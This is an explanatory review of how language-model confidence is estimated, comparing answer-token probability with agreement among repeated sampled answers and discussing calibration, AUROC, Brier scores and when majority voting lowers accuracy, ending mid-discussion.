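# Answer agreement and token probability as signs that a language model is right

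## Two measures of a language model's confidence

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue, not whether the finished answer is true. Confidence estimation assigns each answer a number meant to help people judge whether to trust it.

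Two measures of a language model's confidence are easy to obtain. Local confidence is the probability the model gives to the token it emits, mainly the token that carries the answer. Global confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer when someone asks it the same question many times. A model can also state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"). Researchers call this verbalized confidence, and it can disagree with both of the other measures.

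### How a model produces an answer

A language model assigns each token of a response y₁, y₂, … a probability given the question x and all the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these probabilities. This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.13. People therefore usually work with the sequence log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

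A decoding method turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which does not guarantee the most probable response. Suppose a response can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a response of probability 0.3, but the response that starts with B has probability 0.4. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial responses at each step. Greedy decoding is beam search with a single beam (Zenn and Geiping, 2026, *When are likely answers right?*).

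Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The sampler raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.4, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.97 and 0.03, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

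Many current models write out their reasoning, called the trace, before they answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) describes the split between trace and answer as a parsing convention, since the model assigns probability to the full sequence and a delimiter only marks where the reasoning stops. The split still matters because two samples for the same question can have different traces and different answers.

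### Local confidence

Local confidence is simplest to measure when the model immediately answers a multiple-choice question with a letter. The first token is the whole answer, and its probability is the confidence. Even then, there are two ways to calculate it. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.30, the other three letters a total of 0.10, and words such as "The" or "Let" the remaining 0.60. The raw confidence in B is 0.30. Dividing that by the total probability of the valid letters, 0.40, gives 0.75. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) notes that papers commonly report both under the same name.

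When a model reasons before answering, the first token of its response is no longer a sensible place to look for its answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested this with five instruction-tuned models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the prompt asked for reasoning and the scoring program still read the first character of the response, apparent accuracy fell by 72 to 88%. Searching the same responses for the final answer recovered almost all of the loss. Confidence scores also depend on which token is read. The probability of an opening letter before any reasoning is a different quantity from the probability of the answer token after the reasoning. The second is often very high even when the reasoning is wrong, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then.

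When an answer is longer than one token, the token probabilities have to be combined. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) divides this into choosing which tokens to include (the final answer alone, or the trace as well) and choosing how to average them. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of tokens. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating. For four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.77 and the geometric mean is 0.56, so a single improbable token lowers the geometric mean more. Both means avoid the penalty that the plain product puts on long responses.

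The text before the answer also changes the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities after different prompts, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Most of the effect of context on their comparisons came from the wording of the instruction, and changing where the answer begins had little effect. A figure for "the model's token confidence" therefore means little without the prompt.

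### Global confidence

One measures global confidence by sampling n responses to the same question, extracting the final answer from each, and looking at how the answers are distributed. The procedure grew out of a method for improving accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled several reasoning paths and returned the most common answer (majority voting). They also suggested that the same samples could be used to estimate uncertainty.

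Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compare three ways of turning the distribution into a number. The most common in the literature is the modal share, the fraction of sampled answers that equal the most common one; papers also call it agreement or self-consistency. The gap is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the runner-up. The third measure uses entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answer i. Entropy is zero when all samples agree and grows as they spread out. Lyu and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, which puts it between 0 and 1, and subtract the result from 1 so that a high value means high confidence. (If every sample agrees, the formula divides zero by zero, and one has to set the confidence to 1 by hand.)

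They motivate the comparison with two distributions over ten answers. In both, the leading answer has 50%. In the first, the second answer has 49% and the other eight share the remaining 1%. In the second, the other nine answers share the remaining 50% equally. The table gives the values calculated from the formulas for both distributions and for a third case, used in the next part, in which 20 samples split 11, 6 and 3 over three answers.

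| Measure | 50% against 49% | 50% against nine equal rivals | 11, 6 and 3 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.76 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| 1 − normalised entropy | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The first two columns have the same modal share, but the gap gives the first much lower confidence than the second, while entropy gives it higher confidence. Normalisation can also change the ranking. The last column has lower entropy than the one beside it but gets lower confidence, because it has only three distinct answers and so its entropy is divided by a smaller number. The measures therefore capture somewhat different kinds of concentration, and a result for one need not hold for another.

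Counting identical answers works for numbers and letters. Free text is harder because a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", which an exact string match would count as different answers. Researchers usually group answers by meaning first. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. They use a language model or a smaller model trained to detect entailment to judge this, and then compute the entropy over the groups. They weight the groups by token probabilities in one version, and use only the sampled texts in a simpler, discrete version. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have a strong language model reduce each response to a short canonical answer, and use the share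 of responses with the most common answer as the confidence.

Grouping answers can also introduce errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B in what year or on what day a British broadcaster had launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The procedure put these compatible answers into separate groups and therefore counted the model as uncertain. Arzhantsev and colleagues observe that grouping is even harder for programs and proofs, since two correct programs may have hardly a line of text in common.

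The spread of probability over different phrasings also affects token scores. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoCoA* that the probability of a response covers only one wording, while the probability of its meaning is the sum over all the wordings that express it. A model can therefore be certain of a fact and still give a low probability to each sentence that states it.

### How the two measures fit together

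An identity from elementary probability connects local and global confidence. Let r be a trace and a an answer. Then

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r),

where the sum runs over all traces the model could write. The factor P(a | x, r) is the probability of the answer once the trace is on the page, which is local confidence. The left side is the probability that the model ends up with answer a at all, whatever route it takes. There are far too many traces to add up, so in practice one samples some and counts. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes majority voting in these terms, as a way of marginalising out the reasoning paths.

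For an arithmetic problem, a model might sample 20 traces, of which 11 end in 42, six in 36 and three in 48, and give the answer token in every trace a probability of 0.99. Local confidence is then 0.99 for all three answers. The modal share is 11/20 = 0.55, the gap between the two most common answers is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, and the entropy is about 0.97 nats, against a maximum of 1.10 for three answers.

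Both figures are right, as the identity shows. The probability of 42 is 0.99 for eleven of the 20 traces and at most 0.01 for the other nine, so the average is between 0.544 and 0.549. Almost all of the uncertainty is in P(r | x), which describes which trace the model writes, and the trace is already written by the time the model reaches the last token. This is easy to overlook with greedy decoding, which follows only one trace. That trace might well end in 36 with a token probability of 0.99, while a vote over samples returns 42. The two scores would then be different probabilities for different answers.

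With 20 samples, the modal share is a rough estimate. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats the share of a given answer as a Monte Carlo estimate of its probability p, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.55 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.11, and halving it takes 80 samples. The modal share is also biased slightly upward, because chance partly determines which answer is the most common. Its value depends on the sampling temperature too. Nakkiran and colleagues sample at T = 1, where the shares estimate the model's unaltered answer distribution. Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples at T = 0.4, where the shares estimate the distribution of a sharpened model, whose answers will often agree more. Modal shares from the two set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

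### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. It is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that 70% of answers given with confidence 0.7 are right. A score can have either property without the other, so a correlation with correctness does not establish calibration.

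Spearman correlation and AUROC both measure discrimination, which is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Spearman correlation ranks the scores, ranks correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) in the same way, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A correlation of zero means that right answers tend to rank neither higher nor lower than wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in three of the four right–wrong pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

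Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for entropy over meanings and 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, across 30 combinations of tasks and models (LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral, 7 to 70 billion parameters). The difference is a fair measure of how much grouping answers by meaning helps. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, although the answers were the same. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the prompt must have changed that ranking.

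It also matters which responses one compares. A cross-question comparison uses answers to different questions, and a within-question comparison uses several responses to a single question. In the example with 20 traces, local confidence is 0.99 throughout, so every pair is a tie and the within-question AUROC is 0.5. The modal share cannot rank the responses either, because it is one number for the whole question. But one can score each response by the share of responses that give the same answer. The AUROC of that score is 1 if 42 is correct and 0.21 if 36 is correct, because the responses that answer 42 rank highest in both cases.

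The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence (often ten of equal width), finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If 100 answers have a confidence of about 0.9 and 70 are right, and another 100 have about 0.6 and 60 are right, the ECE is about 0.10. Switching between raw and normalised first-token probabilities can change the ECE by more than that. Karmakar and Chatterjee found an average change of 0.149 across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sentiment task, with an ECE of 0.891 for raw probabilities and 0.066 for normalised ones.

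The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it. Always reporting a confidence of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The decomposition by Zhou and colleagues applies squared error to the share of samples that give an answer. If 42 is right in the running example, the expected squared error of its share is the sum of about 0.012, from having only 20 samples, and 0.20, from the model's probability of answering 42 being 0.55 instead of 1. More sampling shrinks only the first part toward zero.

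Lyu and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, where lower is better, to test confidence measures on eleven models and nine reasoning datasets. For the eight open models (from the LLaMA, Mistral and Olmo families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters), the modal share scored between 0.154 and 0.268, and the geometric mean of token probabilities over the output scored between 0.252 and 0.523. The modal share was the best of their three concentration measures for most open models, while the gap and the entropy measure did slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Agreement clearly did better than raw token probability, but the result is limited. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than every token score. This suggests that the token values were far too high on wrong answers, but the Brier score alone doesn't show whether they would have ranked the answers well.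 Some of the agreement scores are also not far below 0.25, and one is above it.

An answer is confidently wrong if it is wrong and its confidence is above a chosen threshold, so the label depends on which measure of confidence is used. Suppose the correct answer in the example is 36 and the threshold is 0.8. The responses ending in 42 are then confidently wrong by local confidence (0.99) but not by modal share (0.55).

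### Other meanings of "local" and "global"

Papers use "local" and "global" for several different contrasts. Vashurin and colleagues use them in nearly the sense above, with a "local" signal from the model's token probabilities and a "global" one from agreement in meaning with other samples. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) also uses "local" for token-level uncertainty, but its "global" signal is the geometry of the model's hidden states, the internal vectors the model computes while writing one response. The paper uses a single greedy response per question and never compares repeated answers, so its finding that the two signals are almost unrelated doesn't bear directly on answer agreement. In work on decoding, including Zenn and Geiping's, "local" methods adjust each next-token distribution and "global" methods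 target whole sequences. In that usage, the log-probability of a full response is global. Under the definitions above, it belongs with the token scores because it comes from the token probabilities of one response and doesn't count how often the answer recurs.

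## Both measures on the same science and mathematics questions

To compare local and global confidence directly, a researcher would give one model one set of questions, record the probability of each answer token, sample each answer many times, and check both scores against the same answer key. Published studies approximate this design in different ways, and those differences affect what their results mean.

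### Label probability and agreement in up to 20 models

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 open-weight models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Google, mostly on science questions. The models had about 8 to 120 billion parameters. The team measured token probability in one experiment and answer agreement in another.

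To measure token probability, the team showed each model three worked examples and then a multiple-choice question, which it had to answer with only A, B, C or D. Confidence was the normalised probability of the model's most probable letter. Reasoning models wrote their reasoning trace first, and the team used the probability of the letter that followed. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up).

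The agreement experiment covered 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models and seven datasets, with 250 questions from most datasets. The team sampled ten long responses to each prompt, for a total of 685,000. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA. For arithmetic, the team extracted the final number from each response and scored the response by the share of the ten samples that reached the same number. For multiple choice, they split each question into four prompts, each asking whether one option was correct, and scored each response by the share of the ten samples that gave the same verdict.

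Token probability did poorly. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all of the probability on one letter for almost every question, so their confidence hardly varied. The Mistral models were an exception, and among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models kept their probabilities more spread out. Calibration error was higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Agreement did much better: accuracy rose with the share of agreeing samples, and the calibration plots stayed close to the diagonal across model families and datasets. Müller and colleagues present these results mainly as plots, one for each pair of model and dataset, so the two measures are compared here by the patterns in those plots. They used plots because a low ECE does not show that confidence differs between right and wrong answers. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.97 and is right 95% of the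 time has an ECE of only 0.02.

The two experiments also differ in how the ordinary instruction-tuned models answered. They gave a bare letter in one and wrote out their reasoning in the other. Lyu and colleagues found that large models' agreement scores were markedly better calibrated when the prompt asked for an explanation before the answer, so some of the advantage of agreement may come from the reasoning. Müller and colleagues computed two token-based scores on the same long responses as agreement, but neither was a useful sign of correctness. For P(True), they asked the model whether its own answer was true and read the probability of the "True" label, which was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right. Claim-conditioned probability multiplies together a score for each token, and over hundreds of tokens the product shrank towards zero for right and wrong responses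 alike. Neither score is the probability of the answer token, so the study does not compare that probability with agreement on the same responses.

The yes-or-no format may also make agreement look better than it is. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejects every option gets 75% of its verdicts right with perfect agreement. A positive correlation between agreement and accuracy is nearly automatic too. If ten verdicts split seven to three, seven responses score 0.7 and three score 0.3, and exactly one side is right. Suppose the majority is right 80% of the time, whether the split is six to four or ten to zero. The size of the majority is then unrelated to whether it is right. But accuracy is 0.2 in every bin below 0.5 and 0.8 in every bin above it, so the correlation between the bins' confidence and their accuracy is still about 0.90. Müller and colleagues include this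 kind of correlation among their summary statistics. The arithmetic scores share some of the problem, since at most one of several different answers can be right. The calibration plots are better evidence than the correlation, because in this example they would show a step instead of a diagonal.

### The answer-token margin

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) took both measurements from the same responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo answered all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, 64 times each at a temperature of 0.7. It wrote about 600 tokens of reasoning on average before giving an answer letter, and Bahuguna recorded the log-probabilities at that letter.

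The answer-token margin is the log-probability of the option letter the model emitted minus that of the best other letter:

m = log P(a) − max log P(b), over the other options b.

A margin of m means that the emitted letter is eᵐ times as probable as its nearest rival. A margin of 0 is a tie, and a margin of 10 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) means odds of about 22,000 to one. The margin is a form of local confidence, but it still shows clear differences between probabilities very close to 1. With a single rival, probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999999998 give margins of about 10 and 20 nats, though both would appear as 1.00 in a calibration plot. The provider returned only the five most probable tokens at each position, so the list sometimes contained fewer than two option letters. Bahuguna recorded a lower bound on the margin for the 261 of 12,672 responses where this happened.

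If the probability of the answer letter reflected the same uncertainty as a vote over samples, responses that gave a minority answer should have had small margins. Bahuguna tested this on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used, after registering two predictions: the median margin among minority responses would be at least 15 nats, and at least 60% of them would exceed 10 nats. Both predictions held. The median was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one, and at least 75.5% of minority responses exceeded 10 nats. So by the time the model wrote its answer letter, it typically gave that letter a probability close to 1, even when most of its other responses gave a different answer.

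The margin did predict correctness a little when Bahuguna pooled responses to all the questions. It exceeded 10 nats in 82.0% of correct responses and 76.2% of incorrect ones, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Responses with margins above 10 nats were right about 35% of the time, compared with about 28% for the rest. Used as a yes-or-no score, that threshold has an AUROC of about 0.53.

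Even this small advantage disappeared among responses to the same question. On the 186 questions with at least one correct and one incorrect response, the share of correct responses with a margin above 10 nats was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than the share of incorrect ones, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2. The margin therefore helped slightly in predicting which questions the model would get right, but Bahuguna found no evidence that it helped in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question.

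Müller and colleagues argue that once a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, the scores no longer rank answers and no recalibration can restore that information. In the pooled result, Bahuguna's model kept a little ranking information, visible on the logarithmic scale, but it was too weak to change the practical advice.

These results come from one model on one hard benchmark. Bahuguna added them after a workshop had accepted the paper, so no reviewer has seen them, and an attempt to repeat them on a second model produced no usable data. Other work Bahuguna cites is more favourable to token scores. Kumaran (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated option-letter probabilities, with one answer per question. Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), who distinguished within-question from cross-question discrimination before Bahuguna did, found some within-question value in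 every confidence score they tested. Token scores may therefore lack a within-question signal only in models that are as close to certain of their answer letters as Qwen was here.

In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Amador Diaz Lopez also compared the two measures, calling them local and global confidence and defining them in essentially the same way. He reported that they were not interchangeable and disagreed more where sampling was unstable. This is consistent with Bahuguna's results for minority responses and supports the distinction between the measures. However, the summary gives no correlations between the two measures or with correctness, so it doesn't show how large the difference is.

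### When majority voting lowers accuracy

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most probable answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. Bahuguna calls this backfire, and says it occurs on a question when a vote over 64 samples has lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

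Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for a second model, Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger on average than the losses. For example, if there are ten questions, the correct answer might have a probability of 0.2 on six of them, where some wrong answer is more common, and a probability of 0.5 on the other four, where it is the most common answer. A single response is then right 32% of the time on average. A very large vote is right on the four questions and wrong on the six, so its accuracy is 40%.

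The share of questions on which voting backfires sounds worse than it is, because a fall from 5% to zero counts as much as a fall of 47 points, the largest Bahuguna observed for Qwen. A high share also partly reflects low accuracy, since the most common answer from a model that is right about a third of the time will often be wrong. Llama's single-response accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

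Bahuguna then looked at whether agreement could identify the questions on which the vote was right:

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Vote correct | Llama-3-8B: questions | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen was more likely to be right on questions where its answers agreed more. In the top group, 31 of 59 votes were correct, against 42 of 139 in the two lower groups together, a gap of 22 points, or about three standard errors. Bahuguna's conclusion that agreement does not track correctness here, which the paper regards as an unexplained failure, is therefore too strong for Qwen. Qwen's agreement was poorly calibrated, however, because a modal share of at least 0.75 went with an accuracy of only about one half. Llama's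 results show no sign of a relationship in either direction. In its top group, 10 of 35 votes were correct, compared with the 10.6 expected at the bottom group's rate.

The Qwen result is also much less favourable to agreement than the near-diagonal plots of Müller and colleagues, who used GPQA too. Most of their models were considerably larger, and their samples had to agree on whether to accept or reject a single option. In Bahuguna's experiment, the samples had to agree on one of four letters, and the wrong options were designed to be plausible.

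Bahuguna also built a rule that used agreement to decide whether to take a larger vote. The rule drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if its share was at least 0.75. Otherwise it took a vote over 64 samples. For Qwen, the rule was 36.8% accurate, compared with 36.9% for always voting over 64. The accuracies are close because when six or more of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually have the same winner, so the rule makes most of the same errors. It used an average of about 40 samples per question instead of 64.

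### Difficulty as a different target

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, also compared answer-level and token-level measures, but against problem difficulty rather than whether the model under study answered correctly. They defined difficulty as the share of other language models that got the problem wrong.

The researchers used 500 competition mathematics problems from each of two collections, HARP and E2H-AMC, and eight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed problem difficulty from the other seven. They measured answer variation in two ways. For perturbation inconsistency, the model answered seven rewritten versions of a problem, such as a reordered version, a dialogue or a Chinese translation, and the score was the share of answer pairs that did not match. For semantic entropy, the model answered the unchanged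 problem seven times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes this measure closer to global confidence. The token measure was the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over all tokens in the response.

The table gives the average Spearman correlations with difficulty. The last two columns pool both collections and separate the problems the model under study answered correctly from those it got wrong.

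| Measure | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, all | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Response length | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

On correctly answered problems, the two answer-level measures correlated with difficulty at about 0.44 and 0.49, compared with 0.14 for token entropy. A model's answers therefore tend to vary more on problems that other models find hard, even when its own answer is right. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly solved a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the reference models got wrong. On the seven rewritten versions, it gave the correct letter twice, the same wrong letter three times and no usable answer twice. The correlations cover only correct answers, so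 they cannot measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

Among wrongly answered problems, the answer-level measures lost nearly all their advantage, and token entropy did slightly better than semantic entropy. This may be because the problems a model gets wrong are mostly hard, which leaves less variation in difficulty for any measure to track.

Response length did as well as the answer-level measures, even though it doesn't measure confidence. A score can therefore correlate well with difficulty without capturing how sure a model is of its answer. The difficulty rankings are also not very stable. When Bao and colleagues split the eight reference models into two groups of four, the two groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP.

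The comparison between the measures is also limited because Bao and colleagues had the answer-level measures for only four models per collection but token entropy for all eight, so the averages cover different sets of models. They averaged token entropy over the whole response, including every word of the explanation, so its weak correlation is not evidence about the local confidence that Bahuguna measured at the answer letter.

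In another of their examples, Qwen3-8B was asked for (x + 2)² when √(x + 2) = 2. It chose a wrong option on the original wording and the correct option on all seven rewritten versions. Bao and colleagues accurately describe this as a wrong answer with high consistency, but the consistent answer was the correct one. A consistency score attached to the original answer would have given high confidence to an answer the model never chose on the rewritten versions.

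### Whether token probability adds to agreement

Two measures can each be weak and still work better together if they fail on different questions. Vashurin and colleagues built their method, CoCoA, on this idea. They take one response y and compute a token-based uncertainty u₁(y), such as its negative log-probability. They then sample further responses and compute u₂(y), the average dissimilarity between y and those samples, with a small language model judging how similar two texts are in meaning. The combined uncertainty is the product:

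u(y) = u₁(y) · u₂(y).

They tested it on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. They measured success with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is based on how the average quality of the remaining responses changes as the most uncertain ones are withheld first. A ratio of 1 matches a perfect ordering, and 0 is no better than withholding responses at random. Like AUROC, the ratio measures discrimination, not calibration. The table gives averages over the question-answering datasets TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU and GSM8K.

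| Uncertainty score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dissimilarity between all samples | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.543 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.343 |
| Sequence log-probability, combined | 0.484 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Perplexity, combined | 0.571 | 0.613 | 0.647 |

Perplexity ranks responses in the same order as the geometric mean of their token probabilities. Perplexity alone did better than the agreement-based score for all three models, the opposite of what Müller and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues found. Two differences between the studies may explain at least part of the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues used the Brier score, which depends on calibration as well as ranking, while the prediction-rejection ratio depends only on ranking. Vashurin and colleagues tested only base models, while Müller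 and colleagues saw label probabilities collapse mainly in instruction-tuned ones.

Agreement added some information that perplexity lacked, but not much. Adding it to perplexity raised the ratio by 0.02 to 0.04 on question answering and by about 0.05 to 0.06 on translation. On summarisation, the combination improved results for Mistral and Falcon but slightly worsened them for Llama.

The contribution of token probability is harder to read from the table. The combined score beats the agreement-based score in the first row by 0.10 to 0.15, but the two scores also measure agreement differently. The agreement-based score averages the dissimilarity over all pairs of samples, while CoCoA uses only the dissimilarity between the chosen response and the others, which Vashurin and colleagues found to be the better measure. Some of that gain must therefore come from measuring agreement better, not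 from adding token probabilities.

Multiplying the two uncertainties also means that token probability has no effect when every sample matches the chosen response exactly, because u₂ is then zero and so is the product. All unanimous answers therefore get the same combined score, including the unanimous errors that one would most like a second measure to catch. Adding the uncertainties would avoid this, but Vashurin and colleagues found that the product ranked responses better overall than the sum. Exact zeros should also be less common with graded similarity scores than with answer letters.

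A more direct test would hold agreement fixed, for example by taking all the questions on which nine of ten samples agree, and check whether the probability of the answer token separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. Bahuguna's within-question comparison holds agreement fixed in one sense, because all responses to a question have the same modal share, and the margin did not help there. CoCoA's gains come from ranking responses to different questions. Token probability may therefore help to identify which questions a base model has answered well, even if it gives little help in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question.

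## How often agreement among repeated answers means a right answer

Bahuguna measured agreement in two small models on 198 questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used far more data, OpenAI's commercial GPT-4.1 models, and two benchmarks that differ greatly in how many answers are possible.

### 265,000 answers from a course assignment

Ding's data came from 53 participants, called runners, in a graduate computer science course. Each runner compared two conditions on the same questions. One group compared gpt-4.1-nano with the larger gpt-4.1-mini, a second compared mini with and without a chain-of-thought prompt (an instruction to reason step by step), and a third compared mini with the full gpt-4.1. The questions were the GPQA Diamond set and 196 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

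A run is the 50 samples that one runner drew for one question under one condition, at a temperature of 1.0. There were 5,300 runs, or 265,000 samples. On average, 2.5 runners covered each question under each condition.

Ding calculated three quantities for each run:

- C is the modal share of the 50 samples.
- A is sample accuracy, the fraction of the 50 samples that are correct.
- M is majority-correctness, which is 1 if the most common answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

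Suppose 22 of 50 samples answer B, 15 answer A, eight answer C and five answer D. The modal share is 0.44. If B is correct, sample accuracy is also 0.44 and M is 1. If A is correct, sample accuracy is 0.30 and M is 0. M is the label that matters for a system that returns the most common answer, because the user never sees the other 28 samples. Sample accuracy equals the modal share when the most common answer is right and is at most 1 minus the modal share when it is wrong, so a correlation between sample accuracy and modal share partly reflects how the two are defined.

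The people who ran the models wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't log the model versions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues reanalysed the released data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) and noted that the files don't include the temperature either, so outsiders cannot check it.

Accuracy was also lower than in other tests of the same models. The runners' majority answers were right 48% of the time for gpt-4.1, about 52% for mini and 40% for nano. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports GPQA Diamond scores of 66.3%, 65.0% and 50.3%, and an independent evaluation quoted in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* gives 67%, 66% and 49%. The most likely reason for the gap is that most of the runners' prompts didn't ask for reasoning, since mini reached 58% with the chain-of-thought prompt. The audit therefore mainly describes agreement among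 answers that these models give with little or no written reasoning.

### The correlation with correctness

The table gives the average modal share, the accuracy of the majority answer, and the Spearman correlation between C and M. Mini without chain of thought appears three times because all three groups of runners tested it.

| Model (group) | GPQA: mean C | GPQA: majority correct | GPQA: correlation | AIME: mean C | AIME: majority correct | AIME: correlation |
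|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano (first) | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| mini (first) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| mini (second) | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| mini, chain of thought (second) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| mini (third) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| gpt-4.1 (third) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

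All twelve correlations are positive, from 0.20 to 0.59, and each is higher on AIME than on GPQA. They remained clearly above zero when Ding accounted for dependence between runs by the same runner or on the same question. The runners' set-ups also affected accuracy. Mini's majority accuracy on AIME ranged from 24% to 36% across the three groups, although all three used it without chain of thought.

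Ding describes the relationship as weak throughout, but the Spearman coefficient makes it look weaker than it is. M has only two values, so even a perfect separation of right and wrong answers gives a correlation below 1. If q is the share of right answers and no two runs have the same C, then

correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3q(1 − q)).

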